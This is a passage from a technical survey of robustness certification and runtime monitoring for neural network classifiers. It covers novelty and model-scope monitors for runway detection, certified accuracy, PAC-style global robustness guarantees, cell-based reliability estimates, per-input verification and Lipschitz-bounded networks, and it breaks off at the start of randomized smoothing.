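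Many novelty checks don't even measure familiarity very well. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that checks built on a classifier measure whether an input's features are unusual or its label is uncertain, which is not the same as whether the input comes from a new source. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested whether a feature-based check could pick out dogs. The check ranked a random dog as more novel than a random familiar image about 54% of the time (an AUROC of 0.537), where guessing would give 50%. The network's training had not required it to learn the features that separate cats from dogs.

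### Runway images

Two papers from 2026 apply the idea of model scope to aircraft that land by camera. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they examine. An operational-domain monitor checks the system's operating conditions, a novelty monitor checks the input image, and a model-scope monitor checks the network's internal features or output. Under this scheme, many published "out-of-distribution" detectors are model-scope monitors.

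They built one monitor of each type for a network that finds the runway in an image. The operational-domain monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude fell within the allowed ranges for landing. The novelty monitor checked four simple properties of the image, including brightness and saturation. The model-scope monitor used boxes around the network's internal features. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network hadn't seen in training. The last column of this table follows from the figures they report.

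| Monitor | Images rejected | Share of errors caught | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operational domain | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Novelty | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

On these images, passing the novelty check was almost no evidence that the network was right. The novelty monitor rejected 19% of the images and caught 20% of the errors, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 19%. This monitor was deliberately simple, and a more sophisticated one might do better. The model-scope monitor was more selective, but the network was still wrong on 18% of the images that monitor accepted.

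Dario and colleagues corrupted the images in five ways, each at three strengths, and the novelty monitor caught more errors than the model-scope monitor in 14 of the 15 settings. Under the heaviest noise, the network failed on 82% of the images. The novelty monitor rejected all of them, while the model-scope monitor caught only about one error in 17. However, the novelty monitor raised many false alarms in milder conditions. In moderate fog, the network failed on 26% of the images, and the monitor rejected another 59% that the network had handled correctly.

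Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, use "out of model scope" differently, to mean that the network's internal representation of an input lacks the features its predictions rely on. They broke the representation into 512 components and found that a monitor using about 34 of them reached an AUROC of 0.96. However, the out-of-scope images in that test were crops with all four runway corners outside the frame, so no correct answer was possible. The result shows that the monitor can recognise a missing runway, but the test didn't measure whether it notices when the network misplaces the corners of a visible runway, which is the kind of error that matters for familiar inputs.

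### Certificates far from the data

Certificates can't replace the novelty check, because a network can be provably stable on inputs unlike anything in its training data. Franco and colleagues prove this for ReLU networks, building on an earlier result about overconfidence by Matthias Hein and others.

A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions with flat walls, and within each region its scores are a linear function of the input. Take an input $x$ and move outwards through $\alpha x$ for larger and larger $\alpha$. The ray can cross only finitely many walls, so beyond some point it stays in one region for good. The scores there are $Vz + a$ for an input $z$, where $V$ has one row of weights $v_k$ for each label $k$. At $\alpha x$, the lead of label $k$ over label $t$ is

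$$\alpha\,(v_k - v_t)\cdot x + (a_k - a_t).$$

The second term stays fixed while the first grows in proportion to $\alpha$. The label with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ therefore ends up ahead of all the others, and its lead keeps growing.

Changing every coordinate by up to ε can reduce this lead by at most $\varepsilon\|v_k - v_t\|_1$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. As long as the whole box lies in the same linear region, the label is stable if

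$$\varepsilon < \frac{\alpha\,(v_k - v_t)\cdot x + (a_k - a_t)}{\|v_k - v_t\|_1} \quad \text{for every other label } t.$$

The radius a verifier can prove grows with the distance from the origin. In almost every direction, the region's boundaries also spread apart, which leaves room for the larger box. The proof requires that no two labels have the same row of weights in any region, because the gap between their scores would then not grow.

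In the two-cluster drawing, the network's label is stable up to a radius of 2 at (3, 3), in the middle of class A. At (−20, −20), where there is no data, it is stable up to a radius of 25. A novelty check based on the network's highest probability could also accept that point, because the probability approaches 1 as the top class's lead grows. A nearest-neighbour check would easily reject it.

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so no image is far away in the sense of the proof. Franco and colleagues therefore also tested certificates as novelty detectors on real images. They treated an image as familiar if a verifier could certify it, and varied the radius to get an AUROC. This worked reasonably well on MNIST, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.94 against letters, Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. In one of these tests, certificates beat all four standard novelty detectors.

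The results were much worse for networks trained to read German traffic signs. After ordinary adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images, certificates scored between 0.55 and 0.72 as novelty detectors. Franco and colleagues also trained a network with outlier exposure, which uses extra images from outside the task to help it recognise unfamiliar inputs. On that network, the standard detectors scored at least 0.97, but certificates scored only 0.19 and 0.20 against two sets of everyday photographs and 0.34 against house numbers. A score below 0.5 means the unfamiliar images were generally easier to certify than the traffic signs.

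Certificates were more informative about familiar images. In a separate test on traffic signs, requiring a modest certified radius removed about 75% of the misclassified images and only about 11% of the correctly classified ones. The remaining misclassified images had certificates for the wrong label.

### The argument from average accuracy

A defender of novelty checks can accept all this and still point out that a well-tested network is right about most familiar inputs. Because the check filters out unfamiliar inputs, the network's test accuracy should apply to the inputs that pass.

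This argument supports a guarantee about the average error rate. Suppose the network mislabels a share $e$ of familiar inputs and the check accepts a share $a$ of them. Even if every error is among the accepted inputs, the error rate there is at most $e/a$. For the 98.8% accurate MNIST network and a check that accepts 95% of ordinary digits, this limit is 1.2%/0.95, or about 1.3%. Nearly all of these digits are uncovered, so the limit is almost the same for uncovered digits alone. This may be enough for sorting post, where an occasional mistake is tolerable.

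The guarantee requires that the inputs in use come from the same source as the test data and that the check misses few novel inputs. It also covers only average accuracy. Suppose snow partly hides one traffic sign in 500 and the network misreads every such sign. Its overall accuracy can still be 99.8%, but on a snowy road it will misread sign after sign. If the training set contains a few snowy signs, the novelty check may well accept all the signs that the network misreads.

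Testing can't rule out very rare errors either. Valentin and colleagues note that aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years of continuous flight. (A single misread image needn't cause a crash, so the network itself may not have to be that reliable.)

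The average is least informative when someone else chooses the input. In the earlier network with a hidden patch of wrong labels around (3.0, 3.1), if class A is spread evenly over a square with side 2, a patch 0.02 across would affect only one class-A input in 10,000. A test on 10,000 such inputs would miss the patch 37% of the time, but an attacker who knew where it was could hit it every time.

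A nearest-neighbour check gives little protection against this, because a small change to an input can't raise its novelty score by much:

$$s(x') \le s(x) + \|x' - x\|_\infty.$$

An attacker can start from a familiar input whose score is well below the threshold, change each coordinate slightly, and still pass the novelty check. Such inputs exist for real networks. The false 8 that Geng and colleagues found is 0.2 from a training image of a 1, so it would pass a nearest-neighbour check with a threshold of 0.33.

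## What do certificates on a test sample say about inputs outside the sample?

A novelty check gives little protection against small deliberate changes to familiar inputs, and ordinary test accuracy doesn't measure how the network handles them. Certified accuracy measures this as the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate of a given radius around them. When the test inputs are a random sample, it also estimates how often a new input could get its own certificate. It doesn't estimate how often a new input falls inside an already certified region.

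### Certified accuracy and coverage

Suppose a network labels 9,900 of 10,000 test images correctly, and a verifier certifies 6,000 of those at a radius of 0.05. Certified accuracy is then 60%, with a 95% margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0096,$$

or about one percentage point. If the next image comes from the same source, there is roughly a 60% chance that the network labels it correctly and that the verifier, given the same time limit, could certify a box of radius 0.05 around it.

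The 6,000 existing boxes may still contain almost no fresh images, as is the case for handwritten digits at this radius. Write $B(X, \varepsilon)$ for the box of radius ε around a fresh input $X$. Then

$$\text{certified accuracy} \approx P\big(X \text{ is correctly labelled and } B(X, \varepsilon) \text{ is certifiable}\big).$$

Certified accuracy concerns a box that nobody has computed yet, centred on the fresh input, whereas coverage concerns the existing boxes around old inputs. This is why certified accuracy can be 60% while coverage is practically zero.

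Certified accuracy is still useful. Suppose an attacker receives a random clean image and may change each pixel by up to 0.05. For about 60% of images, no such change can make the network give a wrong label, assuming the true label stays the same. The real share may be higher because a verifier sometimes runs out of time. If it found counterexamples for 2,500 of the remaining correctly labelled images and timed out on 1,400, the real share is between 60% and 74%, ignoring sampling error.

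The estimate requires that images be drawn independently from a source that doesn't change between testing and use, and that the builder not have used the test images to train or choose the network. It also requires that the attacker choose only the change to an image, not the clean image itself. An attacker who could also choose the image would pick one of the 2,500 with a known counterexample nearby and succeed every time.

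Even when all of this holds, certified accuracy doesn't identify the safe inputs. The same 60% could come from certifying 95% of the 1s and 20% of the 8s. The only way to find out whether a particular new digit can be certified is to run the verifier on it, which takes computing time while the system is in use.

### How large the certifiable radii are

A certified accuracy holds for one radius, and the choice of radius can change which of two networks looks better. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, therefore estimated the largest certifiable radius for each image separately. They tested 12 standard MNIST networks on the first 100 training and first 100 test images, leaving out the images each network misclassified. For each of the 2,301 remaining network-image pairs, they searched a list of 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399. This took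 about 8,100 hours of processor time, or three and a half hours per pair.

The networks' average radii on test images ranged from 0.027 to 0.068, and their smallest radii ranged from 0.001 to 0.011. On the training images, one network was stable at a radius of 0.012 for every image it classified correctly, while another was stable for 93% of the images it classified correctly. At a radius of 0.04, the first network was stable for 49% and the second for 66%.

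Bosman and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the distributions of radii on training and test images for any of the 12 networks. They conclude that these distributions carry over to unseen inputs. I think this is roughly right, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. With about 100 images on each side, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test they used detects a difference only if the two cumulative curves are about 19 percentage points apart at some radius. The average radius was lower on the test images for ten networks and equal for the other two, although the gap never exceeded 0.007. The comparisons used the same images for all 12 networks, so they aren't independent.

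They also report that the radii of 11 networks fit a log-normal distribution, which means the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve. If the fit were exact, a builder could measure 100 radii, fit the curve and calculate how many unseen inputs have a radius below any given value. But 100 images can't confirm the shape precisely. When Bosman and colleagues took another 400 training images for five of the networks, the log-normal fit no longer passed the statistical test. They attribute this to the test, which they consider too strict for large samples. A simpler explanation is that the log-normal curve is a good but inexact approximation, and the larger sample was big enough to reveal the difference.

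The fit matters most for the smallest radii, because those belong to the most fragile inputs. One of the 11 networks had an average radius of 0.072 on training images, with a standard deviation of 0.038. Under a log-normal distribution with these values, about one image in seven million would have a radius below 0.005. Yet the smallest radius among the network's 95 images was 0.003, the next value below 0.005 on the list. Unless a timeout prevented the search from finding a larger radius, the distribution badly underestimates how common fragile images are. It may describe typical images well, but I wouldn't use it to estimate rare failures.

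An image with a large radius on one network may have a small one on another. Between pairs of networks, the rank correlation of the radii averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. A builder therefore can't assume that an image that is "easy" for one network is easy for every network.

Adversarial training made the radii much larger. One version raised one network's average radius on test images from about 0.07 to 0.22. Another raised it to 0.29 but cut the network's accuracy from 94% to 78%. Both averages are still below 0.33, the smallest distance between two test images.

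The method works less well on photographs because the verifier often runs out of time or memory. For one CIFAR-10 network, it couldn't prove or refute any radius for 30% of the test images after ordinary training and 62% after adversarial training. For a traffic-sign network, between 63% and 85% of the searches left unresolved radii between the largest one proved and the smallest one refuted. A distribution of radii from such a network partly reflects the limits of the verifier.

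### Retraining the same network

Certified accuracy belongs to one particular set of trained weights. Le and Cao trained ten MNIST networks with the same design and data, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights. All ten had nearly the same test accuracy, with a mean of 99.47% and a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. Their certified accuracy on 100 test images varied enormously:

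| Radius | Mean share certified | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The gap between the best and worst networks reached 83 points. Anyone who retrains a certified network, even with the same training procedure, needs to measure its certified accuracy again.

Le and Cao repeated the experiment with networks that detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. The standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six radii they tried, and 11.8 points at the largest. Much of this could be sampling noise. With only 100 images, ten equally robust networks could have a standard deviation of up to about 5 points because each certifies a slightly different set of images. The spread on MNIST is far too large to be explained by sampling noise.

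They also split the 100 images into two halves of 50 and checked whether networks that did well on one half did well on the other. On MNIST, the correlation was at least 0.97, so the differences between networks carry over to fresh images. On the Mars images, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. Le and Cao take this as a warning that a network that does well because of a lucky seed may not do as well on other images. I agree with the warning, but the low correlation doesn't show that certified accuracy fails to generalise. If the networks differ little, their rankings on the two halves will differ by chance.

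Choosing the best of several seeds can overstate a network's robustness. If ten networks are equally robust and each score has independent noise of 5 points, the top score will on average be almost 8 points too high. The builder should choose the network on one set of images and report its certified accuracy on another.

### A guarantee for every confidence level

In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) use a single random sample to assess how stable the network is on inputs it labels with at least a given level of confidence, such as 90% or 99%. The same sample covers nearly all confidence levels at once.

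For each input $x$, their method uses the network's confidence, $\text{conf}(x)$, which is its highest output probability, and $\text{rob}(x)$, an estimate of the distance to the nearest input with a different label. The estimate comes from a local robustness oracle, a program that can be either a verifier or an attack. An input is a counterexample for a radius ε and a confidence level κ if the network is confident about it, $\text{conf}(x) \ge \kappa$, but the estimated distance to a different label is too small, $\text{rob}(x) < \varepsilon$.

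The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw $s$ inputs independently from the data source.
2. Compute the confidence and the oracle's radius for each.
3. For any ε and κ of interest, look for a counterexample in the sample.

The builder also chooses three small numbers. The tolerance γ is the largest probability that a set of counterexamples may have without the sample being likely to reveal it. The value δ is the accepted chance that the sample is misleading. The value $p_{\min}$ is the smallest share of inputs that must reach a confidence level for the guarantee to apply there. The sample then gives a ceiling $\kappa_{\max}$, above which too few inputs are that confident. (Blohm and colleagues write ρ for the radius and ε for the tolerance.)

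Their main theorem is as follows. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of sample, this implication holds for every radius ε and every $\kappa \le \kappa_{\max}$ simultaneously: if the sample contains no counterexample for ε and κ, then

$$P\big(\text{rob}(X) < \varepsilon \;\big|\; \text{conf}(X) \ge \kappa\big) < \frac{\gamma}{p_{\min}}.$$

The sample is large enough if

$$s \ge \frac{2}{\gamma \ln 2}\left(\ln\frac{2}{\delta} + 2\ln(2s) - \ln\big(1 - e^{-s\gamma/8}\big)\right).$$

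Because $s$ appears on both sides, it is found numerically. With δ = 0.01, the solution is 989,534 inputs for γ = 0.0001 and 31,635 for γ = 0.0025.

The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula because each input, however large, becomes a point in a plane with robustness on one axis and confidence on the other. The counterexamples for a given ε and κ fill a corner of that plane, where robustness is low and confidence is high. The theorem requires the sample to be an ε-net, meaning that it contains a point in every such corner whose probability is at least γ. These corners form a simple family of shapes, so a sample of moderate size is likely to meet this requirement.

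By a calculation similar to the rule of three, if we fixed one radius and one confidence level in advance, we would need only about 53,000 inputs without a counterexample to put the probability below 0.0001 with 99.5% confidence. The sample of 989,534 is almost 19 times as large because the guarantee must hold for all the radii and confidence levels together.

Dividing by $p_{\min}$ makes the result much weaker. With γ = 0.0001 and $p_{\min}$ = 0.01, it guarantees only that fewer than 1% of the confident inputs are counterexamples. The same argument gives a stronger limit when more inputs reach the confidence level κ, so if half of all inputs reach it, the limit is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.02%.

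A builder can turn the sample into a lookup table. For each confidence level, the table lists the smallest radius among sampled inputs the network classified with at least that confidence. The system can then look up a radius for a new input without running a verifier. For a random input, the chance that the oracle would measure a smaller radius than the one in the table is less than γ times the number of steps in the table. The largest table in the experiments had 60 steps, so with γ = 0.0001 this chance is below 0.6%.

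### What the experiments showed

Blohm and colleagues ran the procedure 230 times on 40 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, then checked the results on 10,000 test images that neither the networks nor the procedure had used. The results agreed with the guarantee in 211 runs. In the other 19, the results on the test images exceeded one of the predicted limits, usually by a small amount. In the worst case, 1.7% of confidently classified images were counterexamples when the limit was 1%.

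Blohm and colleagues trace most of the failures to particular splits of the data. Without those splits, 5 of 180 runs failed, or 2.8%, compared with the 1% chance of failure they had allowed. The sampling method probably contributed to the failures. They didn't have a million fresh images, so they added random noise to images held back from training, about 12,000 for MNIST and 10,000 for CIFAR-10. A sample of 989,534 therefore contained 80 to 100 noisy copies of each image, which are far from independent draws.

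What the guarantee means also depends on the oracle. A verifier gives a lower bound on the true radius. An attack gives the distance to the nearest counterexample it found, and a closer one may exist. With an attack as the oracle, the theorem therefore limits only how often that attack would succeed, and a better attack could succeed more often. Blohm and colleagues used a verifier only on MNIST networks, the largest of which had 1.7 million parameters. They used an attack on their largest network, a CIFAR-10 model with 9.5 million parameters, and a run on it took about five hours after adversarial training.

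They prove a second theorem for data that differs from the sample's source. Let Λ be the total variation distance between the two sources, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. The limit then becomes

$$\frac{\gamma + \Lambda}{p_{\min} - \Lambda}.$$

With γ = 0.0001 and $p_{\min}$ = 0.01, a shift of half a percentage point (Λ = 0.005) gives a limit of 102%, which guarantees nothing. For a confidence level that half of all inputs reach, the same shift gives a limit of about 1%. When conditions change, the guarantee therefore fails first for very high confidence levels that few inputs reach.

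Even without a shift, the result remains probabilistic. The sample may be misleading, with probability δ, and if it isn't, some confident inputs can still be fragile. A limit of 1% allows up to 10,000 fragile inputs per million, and they could all be of one kind. The theorem concerns only stability, not correctness. Some verifiers can prove stability for every confident input, though Blohm and colleagues describe them as limited to networks with a few hundred parameters.

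### Adding up failure rates cell by cell

A single average from the test set can mislead if conditions in use differ from those in testing. Suppose a traffic-light reader fails on 0.1% of daytime images and 5% of night-time images. If 10% of its images are from night driving, its overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%. If half are, the same network has a failure rate of 2.55%.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, apply this idea to small cells of the input space. They want the probability λ that the network mislabels the next input in operation. If cell $i$ receives a share $Op_i$ of the inputs and the network mislabels a share $\lambda_i$ of the inputs that fall there, then

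$$\lambda = \sum_i Op_i \, \lambda_i.$$

The shares $Op_i$ come from the operational profile, a software engineering term for how likely each input is to occur in use. Estimating them doesn't require labels, so a builder can use raw recordings from the field.

Estimating the failure rate in a cell requires a true label. Zhao and colleagues make the cells smaller than the shortest distance between two data points with different labels, and assume that each cell then has only one true label. If all the labelled data in a cell have the same label, they use that label. If the labels differ, they set the cell's failure rate to 1. If the cell is empty, they use the label that the network itself gives to most random points in it. They then sample more points from each cell with a known label and count how often the network disagrees with that label.

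Certificates can replace some of this sampling. If a verifier has proved that the network gives the correct label throughout part of a cell, failures can occur only in the rest of the cell. If inputs are spread evenly within the cell, as Zhao and colleagues assume, the cell's failure rate is at most the fraction of its volume that the proof doesn't cover.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) builds the estimate into a wider safety argument. Engineers first decide how often the whole system may fail dangerously. They then use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into an accident, to work out a tolerable misclassification rate for the network. Only dangerous errors, such as reading a red light as green, need to count towards this rate. The reverse error mostly causes delay.

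### The two-dimensional example

In Zhao and colleagues' main example, each input is two numbers between 0 and 1. The closest two points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so the researchers divided the square of possible inputs into 250 × 250 cells with sides of 0.004. The average failure rate across the 62,500 cells was 0.30%. Weighting each cell by its operational share raised this to 0.49%, because inputs are most common near the middle of the square, where the boundary between the classes runs and most errors occur.

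The table compares this example with their other tests. The number of cells is the number they actually evaluated.

| Data | Cells | Test error | Average failure rate per cell | Weighted estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Artificial, sparse data | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Artificial, dense data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 170,000 | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.65% |
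| CIFAR-10 | 23,000 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

In the main example, the weighted estimate is less than a third of the test error, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that the network is robust. But if the test points follow the operational profile, the test error is already a direct estimate of λ, so the two numbers should roughly agree.

The empty cells are a likely cause of the gap. If the network mislabels every point in an empty cell, the majority vote gives the cell the wrong label and its failure rate comes out as zero. Even 10,000 labelled points would leave at least 52,500 of the 62,500 cells empty. The other two artificial datasets fit this explanation, since the estimate is almost ten times lower than the test error when data is sparse but much closer to it when data is dense. Smoothing may also contribute, because the method blurs the operational profile over a width of about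 50 cells, which moves some weight away from the error-prone boundary.

The method's confidence bound doesn't include this uncertainty. For the main example, Zhao and colleagues give an upper bound of 0.4899% on λ, barely above the estimate. Their formula gives that bound only if the number they list as the variance is the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the bound should be about 0.88%. Both values are well below the test error of 1.8%.

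### Cells in high dimensions

With images, there are too many cells to go through them all. Even splitting the range of each of MNIST's 784 pixels in half would create 2^784 cells, or about 10^236, and nearly all of them would be empty.

Zhao and colleagues therefore compress each image into a short list of numbers, 8 for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, using a network called a variational autoencoder. They divide this smaller space into cells and evaluate only those where the operational profile is highest. For each selected cell, they generate images and measure how often the network being tested fails in small regions around those images. At the speeds they report, this takes about 20 hours for the 170,000 MNIST cells and 43 hours for the 23,000 CIFAR-10 cells.

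Compression makes it easier to estimate how common different kinds of image are, but small changes to an image still happen in the full space of pixels. Two images in the same compressed cell can differ in hundreds of pixels, so testing the regions around a few of them leaves most of the cell's images untested.

The cells that nobody evaluates also need a failure rate. Zhao and colleagues suggest either using the average from the evaluated cells or assuming the worst, a failure rate of 1. Using the average assumes that rare inputs are no harder than common ones, which is doubtful. Assuming the worst is safe but can raise λ considerably. If the evaluated cells account for 99% of operation, the remaining 1% adds one percentage point to λ, about twice the entire estimate in the two-dimensional example.

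## Can a certificate be computed for each input as it arrives?

Certified accuracy estimates how many new inputs could be certified, but not which ones. A running system can check each input as it arrives by trying to certify a region of radius ε around it. If the attempt succeeds, the system uses the network's label; otherwise, it uses its fallback. The input's distance from older inputs no longer matters because the region is centred on the input itself.

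The runtime check and the certificate are then the same computation, so any input that passes the check is certified. But certifying each input takes computing time, and the proof supports a weaker conclusion than a certificate around a labelled training point does.

### What the proof establishes

Suppose the system receives an input $\tilde x$ and certifies a radius of ε around it. No input within ε of $\tilde x$ has another label. Now suppose that $\tilde x$ began as a clean input $x$, which noise or an attacker then changed by at most ε. Distance is the same in both directions, so $x$ lies in the region around $\tilde x$, and

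$$f(x) = f(\tilde x).$$

The change therefore made no difference to the prediction. The system can conclude this without knowing $x$, or whether anyone changed it at all.

The system has to check all the clean inputs from which the received one could have come. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) call this set the inverse ball in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*. With L2 and L∞ distance it is the ordinary ball or box, but with text it can be different. If an attacker may insert words, the original is the received text with some words deleted, so the certificate has to cover deletions.

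Unlike a training point's label, the label the network gives a new input has not been checked, so it may be wrong even when it is certified. If the network misreads a clean photograph of a stop sign, a certificate for a slightly altered copy proves only that the network misreads both in the same way. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certifiable networks, that certifying correctness would require the true label at the moment of use, and that no current approach comes close to doing so. The system also needs a novelty check, because a network's output can be provably stable even when the input is only static.

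An attacker who can't change an accepted label may still be able to force the system into its fallback. Write $R(x)$ for the largest radius at which the label of $x$ is stable. By the triangle inequality,

$$R(\tilde x) \ge R(x) - \|\tilde x - x\|.$$

Suppose a clean image has a stable radius of 1.5ε. The system would certify it at ε, but an attacker who moves the image by ε could reduce its radius to 0.5ε, and certification at ε would then fail. To rule this out, the clean radius must be at least 2ε, and the certification method must be good enough to prove that the moved image is stable within ε. Researchers usually report the share of clean test inputs they can certify, so a system under attack may use its fallback more often than their figures suggest.

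### Running a verifier on every input

In *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) ran a verifier on each input and rejected those with a small certified L∞ radius. They expected this to catch ordinary mistakes as well as attacks, because misclassified inputs tend to have smaller radii.

Exact verification was too slow to run on each input as it arrives. On an MNIST network with only 100 units, the verifier took 11 seconds on average to decide whether the label was stable at one radius. Finding the largest stable radius to within 0.001 took about nine calls, or more than a minute and a half per digit. A faster method that passes bounds through the layers took 0.24 seconds per call. It found between 44% and 100% of the exact radius, excluding the images for which it proved nothing. Once the builder has fixed a threshold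 radius, the system needs only one call per input.

Liu and colleagues then used the fast method on a convolutional network with 98.6% accuracy. Each call took 0.23 seconds on a desktop processor. They tested 100 images of each kind. The attacks were FGSM, which shifts every pixel by a fixed amount, and C&W and HopSkipJump, which search for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the image.

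| Images | Rejected at radius 0.006 | Rejected at radius 0.010 | Rejected at radius 0.014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 0% | 3% | 13% |
| Misclassified, no attack | 49% | 75% | 97% |
| FGSM, shift of 0.1 | 62% | 95% | 100% |
| FGSM, shift of 0.05 | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| C&W | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without attacks, a threshold of 0.010 would send about 4% of digits to the fallback and reduce the error rate on the rest from 1.4% to about 0.4%.

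The results against attacks are impressive but don't follow from the certificates. FGSM changed pixels by 0.05 or 0.1, while the system certified a radius of 0.01, so a certificate for the attacked image would not have covered the clean original. The method caught these images because they happened to lie close to a boundary between labels. C&W and HopSkipJump search for the smallest change that flips the label, so they stop just past the boundary, where the radius is tiny. An attacker who knew about the check could keep going until the image lay deeper inside the wrong class.

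Liu and colleagues anticipated this and added a test based on the radii of correctly classified inputs, which followed a roughly normal distribution on 25 of their 34 networks. The test checks whether recent radii still fit that distribution. However, the combined rule accepts any input whose radius is at least 0.014, whether or not recent radii fit, so the test doesn't stop an attacker who reaches that radius.

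The method did worse on photographs. A small CIFAR-10 network with 73.7% accuracy took 1.7 seconds per call. The average certified radius was 0.0017 for correctly classified images, almost the same as for FGSM images. That is less than half a brightness step, so a box of that size contains no other image with the standard 256 brightness levels. Liu and colleagues blame the network's low accuracy. Loose bounds may also have contributed, since the average certified radius on MNIST shrank as the networks grew, from 0.023 with three layers of 30 units to 0.010 with five layers of 200. The time per call rose from 0.24 to 1.7 seconds.

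One way to save time is to try a fast verifier first and use a slow one only if it fails. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example on MNIST in which a fast method certified 14% of inputs and a slow one 22%. Running them in sequence certified 36% and took 72 minutes, compared with 156 for the slow method alone. The first two percentages add up exactly to the third, which suggests that the two methods certified different inputs. In theory the slow method should have certified everything the fast one did, but it often failed to finish its calculation. Attacks showed that no verifier could have certified more than 48% of the inputs, so more than half would have gone to the fallback.

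Brau and colleagues still consider exact verification too slow for real-time use on any network of an interesting size. The alternatives are to build a network that is easy to certify or to certify a slightly different classifier.

### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A network's Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how fast its scores can change. If $F(x)$ is the list of scores, then

$$\|F(x') - F(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|x' - x\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } x'.$$

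With a known $L$, one run of the network is enough for a certificate. Suppose label $y$ has the highest score at $x$, and its margin $M$ is its lead over the runner-up. If the input moves a distance $d$, the list of scores moves by at most $Ld$. The quickest way to close the gap between two scores is to lower one and raise the other by the same amount. A movement of length $Ld$ can change each by $Ld/\sqrt2$, because the squares of the two changes then add up to $(Ld)^2$. The lead shrinks by at most $\sqrt2\,Ld$, so the label is stable for every $d$ below

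$$r = \frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

For a margin of 0.5 and a constant of 1, the radius is 0.5/1.414, or about 0.35.

A large margin may certify only a small radius if the network's Lipschitz constant is also large. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but the label changed at a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 around the same image.

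Finding the exact constant of an ordinary network is hard, but multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper limit. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector, and the constant for ReLU units is 1. Ten linear layers with a constant of 2 each give a limit of 1,024, which would reduce the radius in the example from 0.35 to 0.00035. The network's real constant may be far smaller, because successive layers may not stretch the same direction most.

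Researchers therefore design every layer to have a constant of at most 1. Many use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Training then has to produce large margins, since the certificates are otherwise valid but tiny. One method, GloRo, adds an extra "abstain" label with the score

$$F_{\text{abstain}}(x) = \max_{j \ne y} F_j(x) + \sqrt2\,L\varepsilon.$$

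The abstain label's score is highest exactly when the margin is too small for a certificate of radius ε. The network learns during training to avoid abstaining, and if it still abstains in use, that triggers the fallback.

The largest networks of this type now have billions of parameters. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained one with two billion on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network classifies 57.0% of test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 41.2% at an L2 radius of 36/255, or 0.14. A version trained for a radius of 1 reaches a certified accuracy of 22.4%, but its ordinary accuracy drops to 41.0%. On CIFAR-10, with extra training images from a generative model, ordinary accuracy is 92.7% and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14 is 81.7%.

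A radius of 36/255 allows 1,296 (36²) of an image's values to change by one brightness step each. That is about two-fifths of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, but less than 1% of the values in an ImageNet image at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels.

The certificate is valid only if the constant in the formula is not too small. A common method for estimating how much a layer can stretch a vector approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the constant too small and the radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a study that found exploitable errors in GloRo's published code. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks succeeded within that distance.

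Mistakes can also arise when the network that runs differs from the one that was analysed. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists changes during file conversion, rounding, and mismatched image preparation among the causes. For example, many systems divide pixel values by a constant before passing them to the network. If that constant is 0.25, distances become four times as large, so a certified radius of 0.14 after the division is only 0.035 in the original image.

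### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with almost any classifier, including one whose internal workings are unknown. It builds a new, smoothed classifier by majority vote:

1. Make many copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each value.
2. Run the original network, called the base network, on every copy and count the labels.
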